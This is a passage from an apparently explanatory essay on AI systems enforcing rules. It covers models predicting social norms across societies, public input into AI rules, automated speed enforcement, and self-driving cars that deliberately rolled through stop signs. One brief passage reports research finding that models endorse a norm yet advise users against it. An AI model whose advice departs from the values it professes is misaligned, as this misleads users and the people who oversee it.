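In most of those tests, the researchers gave the model a rule, and often the reason for it. Public acceptance has no official text, so a gate system meant to respect it must either predict how residents would judge a visitor or ask the residents.

### Predicting ratings of everyday behaviour

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predict Americans' judgements of manners in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, crying and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus ride, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario had about 40 ratings, and the models had to estimate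 their average.

GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the group's average by a mean of 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 participants' answers did. The participants could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' estimates. With rounding, GPT-4.5 was still closer than 553 participants. In a second study, also with rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 was closer than 97.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 was closer than 96.0%.

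The table shows some of the scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong, with each model's error before rounding. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour less acceptable than people did.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
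| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

Strimling and colleagues suspect that three of the models took "reading in church" to mean reading alone during the service, while the participants thought of hymns and scripture. Mumbling is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema, although it sounds rude in general.

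The models also tended to err in the same direction. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, depending on the pair. A town that checked one model's answer against another's could therefore miss a mistake that both models made.

### An average is an easy target

The participants gave their own ratings, while the models estimated the average rating, which makes it easier to score well. Suppose half of the participants rate an act 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so every participant misses it by 2 points. A model that answers 5 scores better than every participant, even though none of them gave that rating.

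Strimling and colleagues accept that the tasks differed, but argue that people who rate an act's appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think the shared norm is. The same research group then removed the difference in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, where they compared six models with 320 people who also had to estimate the average. The models still clearly beat the average person.

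But the people made different mistakes from each other, so pooling their estimates made them much more accurate. Pooling the models' estimates hardly helped, because the models shared their errors. Combining estimates from people and models worked best. A town could probably improve on its gate system's guess by asking some residents to guess as well.

Manners are also very different from law. Many people would think it rude to play with a phone at a family dinner, but few would want a rule against it, and the participants didn't have to say whether anyone should step in. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) is closer to law. It uses language models to replicate three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and the meaning of contracts. The model is still estimating what people think, and a court would have to decide how much that should count.

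Knowing a norm also does not make a model follow it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes this point about the study in his blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), quoting Yudkowsky's comparison with the examinations of imperial China, which selected officials who could write convincing essays on Confucian ethics, whether or not they lived by those ethics. There is some evidence that models have a similar gap. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found that models often endorsed thinking before acting but then advised users to act on impulse.

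### Ninety societies

Models do much worse at telling societies apart. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 to +2.5. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

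All four models underestimated the differences between societies. The spread of their estimates was less than half that in the survey, so a model would typically put two societies that differed by 2 points less than 1 point apart. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey was only 0.23 to 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting and badly on ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which would give models more to learn from.

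Both the American and the international study included GPT-5. Its average error was 0.81 points on the American scale, or 9% of the scale's length, and 0.87 points on the shorter international scale, or about 17%. The scenarios and samples differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

Asking in the local language helped modestly, but none of the models reproduced the difference between Algerians' and Saudis' answers to the same Arabic questionnaire, whether asked in English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was the second-closest country. A gate system in Riyadh might therefore judge visitors by the model's estimate of American opinion if its developer forgot to mention the city.

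The survey is an imperfect measure of what the public accepts, because about 70% of the respondents in a typical society were students. But that doesn't seem to explain the poor results. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to predict students' ratings and compared its predictions with the students' actual ratings, the correlation was 0.30, up from 0.28.

On average, all four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than the respondents did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points. One reason may be that the models learned from decades of writing and picked up some norms that people have since relaxed. The article that first reported the survey is titled *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Eriksson and colleagues did not establish the cause. If old text is the cause, the models have a mild version of the zombie-law problem even without being given any laws.

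Models have similar trouble estimating people's moral values. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that compared models' estimates with the answers of 90,802 people in 48 countries. The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as Canada and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The study mainly tested older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, but newer models' trouble with everyday norms suggests that the problem persists.

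### Where people disagree

People within a country disagree, so identifying the right country is not enough for a model to tell what the public accepts. For this reason, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) warn in *Whose Norms?* against giving each country one fixed label.

To study how models handle disagreement, Taubenfeld and colleagues wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and asked ten people per dilemma which action was better. They then asked 25 models for advice, 20 times per dilemma. Where people split about evenly, a typical model still recommended the same action more than 91% of the time. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models, more than 83% of the answers favoured the same action, so a user who asked a second assistant would probably get the same advice.

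The researchers had told the models to commit to one action, so they couldn't present both sides, but that doesn't explain why different models chose the same side. Ten people are also a small sample. If 70% of the public prefer one action, ten people picked at random will split five to five about one time in ten, so some of the "divided" dilemmas may have had a clear favourite.

Even where at least eight in ten people agreed, some leading models recommended the opposite in 15–20% of cases. For example, they encouraged people to express their emotions where most people favoured staying composed.

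In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgments with people's on 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. On the dilemmas that divided commenters most, the share of OpenAI models' answers that called the conduct acceptable differed from the commenters' share by about 34 percentage points. The models usually called the conduct acceptable. They also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common.

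In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of who should receive a donated kidney, people could say they were undecided. In cases where people did so, the models expressed no indecision in more than three-quarters of their responses.

A model that always picks one side may also favour the same part of the public each time. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of American adults. Most models gave more weight than the average American to moral concerns that liberals emphasise, and less to those that conservatives emphasise. The gap was wider for more capable models. The study used few questions and responses, so its author calls the results preliminary.

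Training may contribute to this loss of variety. It could turn a modest majority among people into a near-certain answer from the model, just as it can exaggerate an AI judge's slight preference. But none of these studies traced the cause.

### Surveys, conduct and panels

If a model can't reliably predict what residents accept, the town has to find out another way, such as a survey, but survey results depend on the exact question. People who judged whether a dog broke a building's pet code were more lenient than people who only described the dog. The word "appropriate" is also ambiguous, because people may answer with their own opinion or with their impression of everyone else's. In Riyadh, people's own opinions and their impressions of others' opinions were 24 percentage points apart because people misjudged what others thought, which is called pluralistic ignorance. If Strimling and colleagues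 are right that raters mostly report the norm as they perceive it, the average rating could contain the same mistake, and a model that predicted the rating perfectly would repeat it.

The town could instead record what residents do and how they react to what others do, for example by complaining to the warden. Because nobody is questioned, this avoids polite answers, but silence is hard to interpret. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, distinguish norms about conduct from metanorms, which are expectations about who will respond to a violation and how. Residents may disapprove of the couriers but consider it the warden's job to stop them, and on camera this would look like acceptance. Complaints overstate disapproval, because a few annoyed people can make most of them. The Reddit judgements have a similar weakness, since they come only from people who chose to comment.

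A deliberative panel brings together a few dozen residents, ideally chosen by lot, to hear evidence and argue before making a recommendation. On cargo bikes, they might hear from parents, the warden and the family of the child the van hit. The town gets reasons along with a verdict, and may learn of a compromise that no survey had offered. But the panel's organisers choose the witnesses and frame the question. The members also become better informed than their neighbours, so their verdict is closer to what Gabriel calls informed preferences than to what the public accepts now. If the gate follows that verdict, it may surprise residents who never heard the evidence.

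### Asking the public about a model's rules

Developers have tried some of these methods on the documents that govern their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" using Polis, an online platform where people vote on proposed statements and can add their own (*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The results became 75 principles, which the organisers compared with an existing set of 58 (Axios, *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people*, 2023). Anthropic put the overlap in values between the public constitution and its own at roughly 50%. The researchers then trained a model to follow the public's principles (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

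Unlike an ordinary survey, the process let members of the public raise subjects that Anthropic hadn't thought of. But people who vote for the same sentence may still disagree about how to apply it, as the five AI judges did with the rule on equality. Someone also has to merge hundreds of suggestions into a usable list, and the wording they choose can matter as much as the votes.

For its 2025 work on collective alignment, OpenAI asked people to judge particular answers instead of principles. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 requests on which people might disagree about the ideal response. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. OpenAI also had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content,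 sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may partly explain why it agreed with the participants. Participants also judged each answer on its own, without weighing the wider effects of a rule. For example, someone might reasonably prefer a chatbot that writes erotica on request without having considered how it would protect children. All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

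OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into rules, an automated search and a researcher's reading of the responses. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated search missed. OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred some and rejected others, but didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

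OpenAI's next project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), tried to record people's reasons in a form that others could check. It collected explicit criteria for judging answers to contested requests. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings that the researchers had not used to build the scores. Recording reasons helps with the problem of interpretation, since two people may prefer the same answer for different reasons and then disagree about the next request.

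Anthropic (2026) has since surveyed far more people, nearly 52,000 Americans, but about broader matters. It reported, among other things, that 64% feared AI would cause job losses. Such findings may help a company set priorities, but a developer could not use them to decide how strictly a gate should read a by-law. Anthropic has also begun talks with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others, which it hopes may inform Claude's constitution. These people can offer careful arguments, but they are not a sample of the public.

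In all of these projects, the company decides what to do with the answers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique published by the *California Law Review*, objects that Anthropic's constitution places the company above everyone else and may close off questions that should remain open to public debate. Much the same objection applies to OpenAI's internal reviews. Some filtering is hard to avoid, since a preference about single answers may make a bad general rule, but the public cannot overrule the company's decisions.

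### Sixty per cent in favour

Even with a perfect survey, the town must still decide how to combine the answers. Suppose a state statute bans delivery robots from public parks. The town asks residents to rate three policies for its park gate from 0 (intolerable) to 10 (ideal), with anything above 5 counting as acceptable. Letting the robots in is acceptable to 60% of residents, while 15% object mildly and 25% object strongly.

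| Policy | 60% in favour | 15% mildly against | 25% strongly against | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit robots | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4.80 | 0 |
| Admit them at walking pace | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 4 |
| Keep them out | 3 | 6 | 10 | 5.20 | 3 |

The average for admitting robots is 0.60 × 7 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 4.8, and the others follow in the same way. Three common rules for combining the ratings give different advice:

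- **Majority:** admit the robots, because 60% of residents rate that policy highest.
- **Highest average:** keep them out, because the opponents feel much more strongly than the supporters.
- **Least objection:** admit them at walking pace, because no group rates that policy below 4.

Unlike a majority vote, an average takes into account how much people care, but it relies on everyone using the scale the same way. If the 60% had rated keeping the robots out at 2 instead of 3, that option's average would have fallen to 4.6, and the highest-average rule would have let the robots in. The least-objection rule protects people who would be badly affected, but it lets a small group block a policy by giving it a zero.

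The calculation leaves out the statute, although two of the three policies would break it. The survey should at least mention the ban, since some residents may have assumed the robots were legal when they approved of them. Whether public acceptance should ever override a law is a separate question.

A model that predicted residents' average ratings as well as GPT-4.5 predicted Americans' ratings of manners would estimate about 4.8 for admitting the robots. That looks like mild indifference, even though a quarter of the residents find the robots intolerable. The model would need to predict the whole spread of ratings to reveal that opposition.

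## Traffic law: complete enforcement and exact obedience

Few town officials could say how far their park rules differ from what visitors do and what the warden overlooks. These differences are easier to study for speed limits, because the limit is a number on a sign, roadside sensors record drivers' speeds, and many police forces publish the speed at which they start to act.

### The limit, the traffic and the police threshold

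The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) covers places where nothing slows drivers down, away from junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras. These are the results for cars in 2024.

| Road | Cars over the limit | Cars more than 10 mph over |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph roads | 43% | 4% |
| Single carriageways with a 60 mph limit | 9% | 1% |
| Motorways (70 mph) | 44% | 7% |

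The Department for Transport expects less speeding across the whole road network than at these sites. Even here, drivers take the limit into account. The average speed on 30 mph roads was 30 mph, and the share of cars above the limit has fallen from 51% in 2018. In practice, the norm seems to be to drive close to the posted limit without treating it as a maximum.

The police have their own norm for enforcing speeding law. *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences (2025)* (Hatton, 2025) sets out the thresholds that the National Police Chiefs' Council recommends to forces across the UK.

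| Limit | Limit plus device tolerance | Course or fixed penalty from | Court from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 22 mph | 24 mph | 35 mph |
| 30 mph | 32 mph | 35 mph | 50 mph |
| 40 mph | 42 mph | 46 mph | 66 mph |
| 50 mph | 52 mph | 57 mph | 76 mph |
| 60 mph | 62 mph | 68 mph | 86 mph |
| 70 mph | 73 mph | 79 mph | 96 mph |

Only part of this margin allows for measurement error. An approved device may overstate a speed by at most 2 mph, or by 3% at speeds above 66 mph. A driver recorded at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone was therefore going at least 31 mph and broke the law, but the police will usually do nothing.

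The guidance acknowledges that publishing these figures has created a "pseudo speed limit", because many drivers know they are unlikely to face action below them. Forces may still prosecute at lower speeds, case by case. An officer might send a driver to court for slightly exceeding the limit near a school, but let another off with advice on a well-lit road in fair weather. Cameras, however, detect a significant majority of offences and can't take such circumstances into account. For drivers caught by camera, the threshold is a crude replacement for the officer's discretion, since it allows everyone the same few miles per hour over the limit whether or not children are nearby.

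Anthony Bangham, a chief constable who spoke for British police chiefs on road policing, told a conference that drivers could face action as soon as they were over the speed limit. He later had to explain the remark, and wrote in *Road enforcement must be proportionate but the limit is the limit* that taking drivers to court for being 1 mph over "would not be proportionate or achievable". Automation could make such prosecutions achievable, and then the police would have only proportionality to justify not bringing them.

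Other forces tell drivers less. When asked for its thresholds, the Police Service of Northern Ireland confirmed that it held relevant information but declined to release it (PSNI, 2025). New Zealand Police make no operational allowance for measurement uncertainty and rely on annual calibration instead. An AI system advising motorists could look up the limit in all three places, but it could look up the tolerance only where the police had published it.

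It is harder to establish what the public accepts. According to Business Motoring's *Summer months see speeding spike as police find drivers doubling limit*, research by the RAC, a British motoring organisation, found that 55% of drivers believe the UK has a culture of speeding. The police lead on roads, Jo Shiner, took this to mean that most drivers think there is a culture in which speeding is acceptable. But the drivers were describing other people, as the men in Riyadh were when they guessed their neighbours' views. In separate research, 86% of drivers supported measures against excessive speeding. That is hard to reconcile with general approval of speeding, though it doesn't show what they think of someone driving at 34 mph in a 30 mph zone.

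### What happens to the penalty

Complete enforcement means that the authorities detect every breach of a rule and act on it. It can change a law a great deal without altering a word of it, and a simple model from the economist Gary Becker shows why. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Becker treated a would-be offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the punishment he can expect. For a fine, the expected penalty is the chance of detection times the amount:

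$$\text{expected penalty} = p \times f$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the authorities catch and fine the offender, and $f$ is the fine. Suppose the fine for speeding is $200, and a commuter speeds once on the way to work and once on the way home, 250 days a year.

| | 1% of breaches detected | Every breach detected |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty for one breach | $2 | $200 |
| Expected penalty for 500 breaches a year | $1,000 | $100,000 |

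The legislature may have set the fine at $200 because it knew that the police would catch few speeding drivers. If they catch one in a hundred, the expected penalty is $2, so the legislature would have to cut the fine to $2 to keep that penalty the same under complete enforcement. The limit would then work like a toll, with every speeding driver paying a little. If the legislature leaves the fine at $200, the expected penalty becomes a hundred times higher. The statute doesn't show which outcome the legislators would have preferred, because they never had to consider the choice.

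The commuter would slow down rather than pay $100,000. When New York put speed cameras in school zones, speeding during school hours fell by 63% at those sites and injuries from pedestrian crashes fell by 17%, according to the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center. If the commuter cut his breaches by the same proportion as speeding fell, he would commit 185 a year and owe $37,000. That is still ruinous for driving slightly too fast, but speed limits are meant to reduce injuries, and the fall in New York suggests that stricter enforcement can serve the purpose of a law as well as its letter.

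Some penalties are difficult to scale down. Parliament could cut a speeding fine to a few pence, but it couldn't shrink a driving ban so easily. In Britain a fixed penalty for speeding brings a fine and three penalty points, and a driver who collects 12 points within three years normally loses his licence for a time. For a minor offence the police can offer a speed awareness course instead, but not to someone who has attended one in the previous three years. Suppose the commuter drives in Britain, the police act on every breach, and each penalty takes effect at once. He gets the course on Monday morning, and by Wednesday morning he has 12 points.

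The penalties are also designed for a manageable number of offenders. Auto Express' *Speeding hits an all-time high! Over 2.5 million drivers caught in 2024* reports the highest Home Office speeding figures for England and Wales since comparable records began in 2011. Across all motoring offences in the Home Office figures, just over half led to a training course and 12% went to court. More than four in ten cars exceed the limit on open 30 mph roads, so complete enforcement would produce far more cases, at least until drivers adapted.

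### Fifty-two programs for one journey

An automated system has to count breaches of the law before it can act on every one. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and John Nelson, tested how programmers would do this. Two of them presented the paper at a Stanford conference on robotics and law, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). Speeding looks like the easiest offence to automate, because a program only has to compare a car's speed with the limit. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, explains that speeding is an offence of strict liability, so a driver is guilty whatever his reasons.

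Researchers fitted a sensor to a recent car and recorded its speed over an hour-long commute. They gave the same speed data and speed limits to 52 programmers, who each wrote a program to find violations and issue mock tickets. One group had instructions to apply the letter of the law, another to apply its intent, and a third worked from a detailed specification that had been through legal review. The results ranged from no tickets at all to a separate ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The detailed specification narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

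One cause was that speeding laws do not define how long an offence lasts. The researchers, quoted in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), say their programmers had to decide whether to treat each reading above the limit as a separate offence or a run of consecutive readings as one, and whether a longer run was more serious. These questions do not arise for an officer with a speed gun, who takes a reading, stops the car and writes a ticket.

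In an invented example, a car in a 30 mph zone travels at 34 mph for two minutes, slows to 29 mph for a few seconds behind a bus, and then travels at 33 mph for another minute. A sensor measures its speed every second.

| How the program counts | Tickets | Fines at $200 each |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit | 180 | $36,000 |
| Every unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 | $400 |
| One offence per journey | 1 | $200 |
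| Only speeds of 35 mph or more | 0 | $0 |

The first three programs all enforce the letter of the law. They differ in what they count as one offence, and reading the text more strictly would not help a programmer choose among them. The last program allows a tolerance, as the British police do, and a programmer might well add one if told to serve the law's intent. But he would have to pick the number himself, and another programmer with the same instruction might pick 32 or 40.

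The programmers were not lawyers, the tickets were not real, and the data came from a single drive, so the experiment can't show how many tickets a working system would issue. A government that automated its speed limits would presumably notice if a commuter received 180 fines in three minutes, but it might miss a less extreme choice that a programmer had made without telling anybody, such as issuing two tickets instead of one. The specification reduced the variation in ticket counts because someone with legal knowledge had made many of these choices in advance, which amounts to writing a more detailed law.

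The same four researchers later argued against removing people from such systems altogether, in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015). They note that for some offences machines can already detect the breach, identify the offender and impose the punishment. They regard inefficiency as a safeguard, because legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that officials would be lenient. If a government automates one part of the process, they want it to preserve or increase the inefficiency elsewhere. For example, it might let cameras record every speeding car but require a police officer to review the circumstances before signing each penalty notice.

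Requiring an officer to sign each notice would limit the number of penalties, since officers can sign only so many a day. But it would not ensure that they chose the right drivers to penalise. A published threshold limits the number more openly and without wasting officers' time. However, an officer can excuse a driver who had a good reason, which a threshold alone doesn't allow.

### Cars that cannot speed

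A government could also make speeding impossible instead of punishing it. Heavy lorries already come close to this on motorways. In 2024, 34% of articulated lorries exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and 36% did so on single carriageways, but only 2% did on motorways. The Department for Transport suggests that the motorway figure may be low because the law requires lorries to have a device that holds them to 56 mph, which is below their motorway limit of 60 mph. The device enforces the same maximum speed everywhere, so it does not stop a lorry from speeding outside a school.

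Newer devices take account of the road's speed limit. According to Auto Express' *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars*, new models in the European Union and Northern Ireland have had to include a system that warns drivers when they exceed the limit since 2024. The RAC and other campaigners want Britain to try a version that cuts the throttle, chiefly to deal with repeat offenders. They have a serious case, since drivers or riders who were breaking the limit contributed to about a fifth of fatal collisions in 2024, according to official figures cited by Business Motoring.

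The German legal philosopher Klaus Günther is wary of where such technology could lead. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (2026), he compares it with a concrete speed bump. A driver who goes over the bump fast risks damaging her car, but she still decides whether to slow down. A module that controls the car's speed does not give her a stronger reason to obey, because it leaves her nothing to decide.

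Günther criticises two ideals, perfect compliance and a perfect law that would determine exactly what each person must do in every situation. His main example comes from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Niblett, who in 2017 described "microdirectives", orders that a computer generates for one person at one moment. A driver with 12 years' experience might have a speed limit of 51.2 mph at 3:27 on a rainy Tuesday afternoon. The legislature would set only the goal, such as safe and smooth traffic, and the system would calculate each limit from data about the weather, the road and the driver.

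If this worked, the letter of the law would always match its purpose. A general limit of 30 mph is too strict for a skilled driver on an empty road at dawn and too lax for a nervous one in fog, whereas Casey and Niblett imagine directives that are neither too broad nor too narrow. But the mismatch could reappear in the goal the system is given. Someone has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth one injury, and whether noise, exhaust fumes and children who would like to play in the street count at all. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a system that optimises hard will sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out, and a speed limit that looked precise to a tenth of a mile per hour would make the omission harder to notice.

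Günther himself warns that, to issue such directives, the state would have to know a great deal about every driver, while drivers would not know how it had set their own limits or what limits it had given others. An ordinary sign gives everyone on the road the same limit, so they can complain about it together. If one driver's limit is 51.2 mph and her neighbour's is 43.7, neither can judge whether the other has been treated fairly, and Günther expects solidarity between citizens to break down. He also warns that power would move from the legislature to the officials who run the system, or to private companies, which he notes often hold more data about people than governments do.

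Günther also warns that people would lose the habit of judging for themselves. In his view, a legal norm is addressed to someone who can understand it, apply it to her own situation and bring herself to follow it. Because she could have done otherwise, others can hold her responsible, and she can ask the legislature to justify the rule. A society that automated understanding, applying and following norms would have less use for moral judgement and might lose the capacity for it. Günther adds Mulligan's earlier point that perfect enforcement makes it harder to build momentum to change unjust or unwise laws.

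This second warning is a prediction, and Günther supports it with other scholars' arguments rather than evidence about people who have lived under such controls. It seems doubtful for speed limits taken alone. A lorry driver who can't exceed 56 mph still has to judge the distance to the car in front, and it is hard to believe that the restriction makes him less honest with his customers. Perfect enforcement also may not always protect bad laws. If every driver got a ticket for doing 31 mph, voters might get the limit changed at the next election. Mulligan's point applies better where a device makes it impossible to break the law, because then there are no penalties to anger people.

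Günther doesn't reject the technology outright. He admits that it would be difficult to argue in public against a chip that stops a car from speeding or a drunk driver from setting off. He thinks the question is one of degree, and that the danger lies in extending such controls until responsibility becomes unnecessary.

A vehicle that enforces the speed limit itself can delay a driver in an emergency. British law exempts fire, ambulance and police vehicles from the limit if keeping to it would hinder the purpose they are being used for. The drafters wrote that purpose into the text of the rule. But in November 2021, as Hatton explains, a court ruled that blood bikes, the motorcycles on which volunteers carry blood to hospitals, do not meet the legal definition of an emergency vehicle. Suppose a rider is speeding to deliver blood to a patient who will die without it. A police officer who stops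 him can let him go on, and if a camera records the offence, he can still deliver the blood and plead his case afterwards. If the motorcycle itself enforces the limit, he cannot speed and the blood arrives late.

### Self-driving cars among human drivers

A self-driving car has to apply traffic law to its own driving on roads where other drivers follow a looser version. Exact obedience can fail there for mundane reasons. In 2009, one of Google's first test cars could not get through a four-way stop because it was waiting for the other cars to stop completely, and their drivers kept inching forward.

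Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which controls the car while a human supervises, included an option to copy the many American drivers who roll slowly through junctions where every road has a stop sign. The car would do this only if it was travelling below 5.6 mph, the speed limit on every approach was 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and it had detected no relevant cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. In early 2022, after discussions with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes that the feature had caused.

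A stop sign is meant to provide a safety margin, because drivers and sensors sometimes miss a cyclist. A full stop serves that purpose even though it looks pointless whenever the road turns out to be empty. Tesla could have defended the feature as faithful to the sign's purpose, since stopping protects nobody if nobody is near the junction, but that defence depends on the car having seen everyone.

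The recall also suggests that tolerance for individuals doesn't extend to manufacturers. A police officer who ignores a rolling stop excuses one driver on one occasion. When Tesla wrote the rolling stop into its software, it made the breach a standing policy for thousands of cars, which a regulator could find in a document. An AI system that learns a practised norm from many separate acts of forgiveness may be wrong to conclude that anyone would forgive the practice as a general rule.

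Waymo's driverless taxis had a reputation for timidity. During 2025, passengers and reporters noticed that the cars had begun to merge, change lanes and pull away more boldly. The company confirmed that it had made them more assertive, because a car that hesitates too much disrupts the traffic around it.

Many driving habits are compatible with the letter of the law, because traffic codes leave a lot to convention, such as how large a gap to accept when merging or how to show at a junction that you intend to go. A car that learns these habits is learning what the text leaves out, much as the robot mover in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example needed to learn to go round a vase. Rolling through a stop sign, however, contradicts the text. A system that learns only from recordings of traffic might not be able to distinguish the two kinds of habit, since drivers do both.

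Waymo's cars have broken clear rules as well. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped one that had made an illegal U-turn. In December, Waymo issued a recall to correct its software after NHTSA began investigating reports that its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Neither case has been traced to the more assertive style, and the cars may just have misread the situation. But the school bus rule protects children crossing the road, so a developer would want its cars to follow it to the letter, whatever other drivers do.

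The officers in San Bruno couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. A California law that took effect in July 2026 partly fills this gap by letting police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company behind the car, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The law treats a breach mainly as evidence about the software. That makes sense, because a fine meant for an individual driver would do little to deter a large company, while a pattern of notices might lead the department to restrict the company's permit.

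Britain has written some tolerance into statute. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally", and the Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must also set safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves open whether the occasional infraction may be deliberate. A careful and competent driver might well do 33 mph in a 30 mph zone, and the police would let her, but a developer who programmed a car to do so would be relying on the "pseudo speed limit" that police chiefs regret having created.

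Becker's formula suggests that developers should be more cautious than drivers about speeding. A self-driving car records its own speed continuously, so a regulator who can demand the records can detect every breach. If a human driver's chance of detection is 1%, a company that designed its cars to speed as people do would face a hundred times the expected penalty for the same conduct under the same law.

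A car that obeys traffic law exactly also affects people who never agreed to do the same. On a road with one lane in each direction, a taxi that keeps to 30 mph holds everyone behind it to 30 mph. With enough such cars, actual speeds would move towards the legal limit without any new cameras or tickets. That would probably save lives near schools. But where the limit is far too low and everyone has long ignored it, the same cars would in effect enforce a rule that the council never got round to changing.

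### Other limits that rested on labour

Speed limits are among many laws whose effect depended on how much work officials could do. American police may generally watch a person in public without a warrant, but following someone day and night takes a team of officers, so they used to do it rarely. Software that can follow everyone at once would remove that restraint without changing what the law permits. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes replacing this kind of restraint with an explicit cap on the number of searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department partly concerns the same problem. The department wanted to be free to put Claude to all lawful uses, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The surveillance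 exclusion fits the pattern because American agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and most people were protected because no agency had enough analysts to piece the records together. The weapons exclusion fits less well, since Anthropic's main objection there was that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human.

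## Arguments for keeping to the letter and for departing from it

Officials have never had time to enforce every rule, so legislators could leave a harsh or outdated one in place without doing much harm. An AI system is fast enough to enforce them all, so a town that installs one must decide whether the system should apply the rules as written and, if not, what should guide it instead.

### Planning around published rules

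People can plan only around rules they can find out in advance. They can look up the words of a by-law, but not an AI system's estimate of its purpose or of what the public would accept, so the system should apply the words. Scalia (1989), in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules*, recalls the emperor Nero, who reputedly posted his edicts high up on columns so that they would be harder to read and easier to break. People would find the gate system's prior even harder to read than those edicts. Kolt and colleagues cite Fuller, among others, for the ideal behind this argument, that laws should be public, free of arbitrariness and equally applied.

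Scalia's essay is about whether judges should lay down general rules or decide case by case, so it supports clear rules more directly than literal readings of them. And people often plan around practice instead of the text. The ranchers of Shasta County relied on their neighbours' norms, and many British drivers rely on the speed at which the police start to act. If an AI system began applying the rules literally in either place, people's plans would fail even though the text hadn't changed. Predictability therefore favours whichever standard people already use, which is the letter only where they consult it. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), Schauer avoids arguments from certainty and predictability, which he thinks lawyers frequently overstate. He treats rules mainly as devices for allocating power.

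### Who makes the law

The argument from power has three premises:

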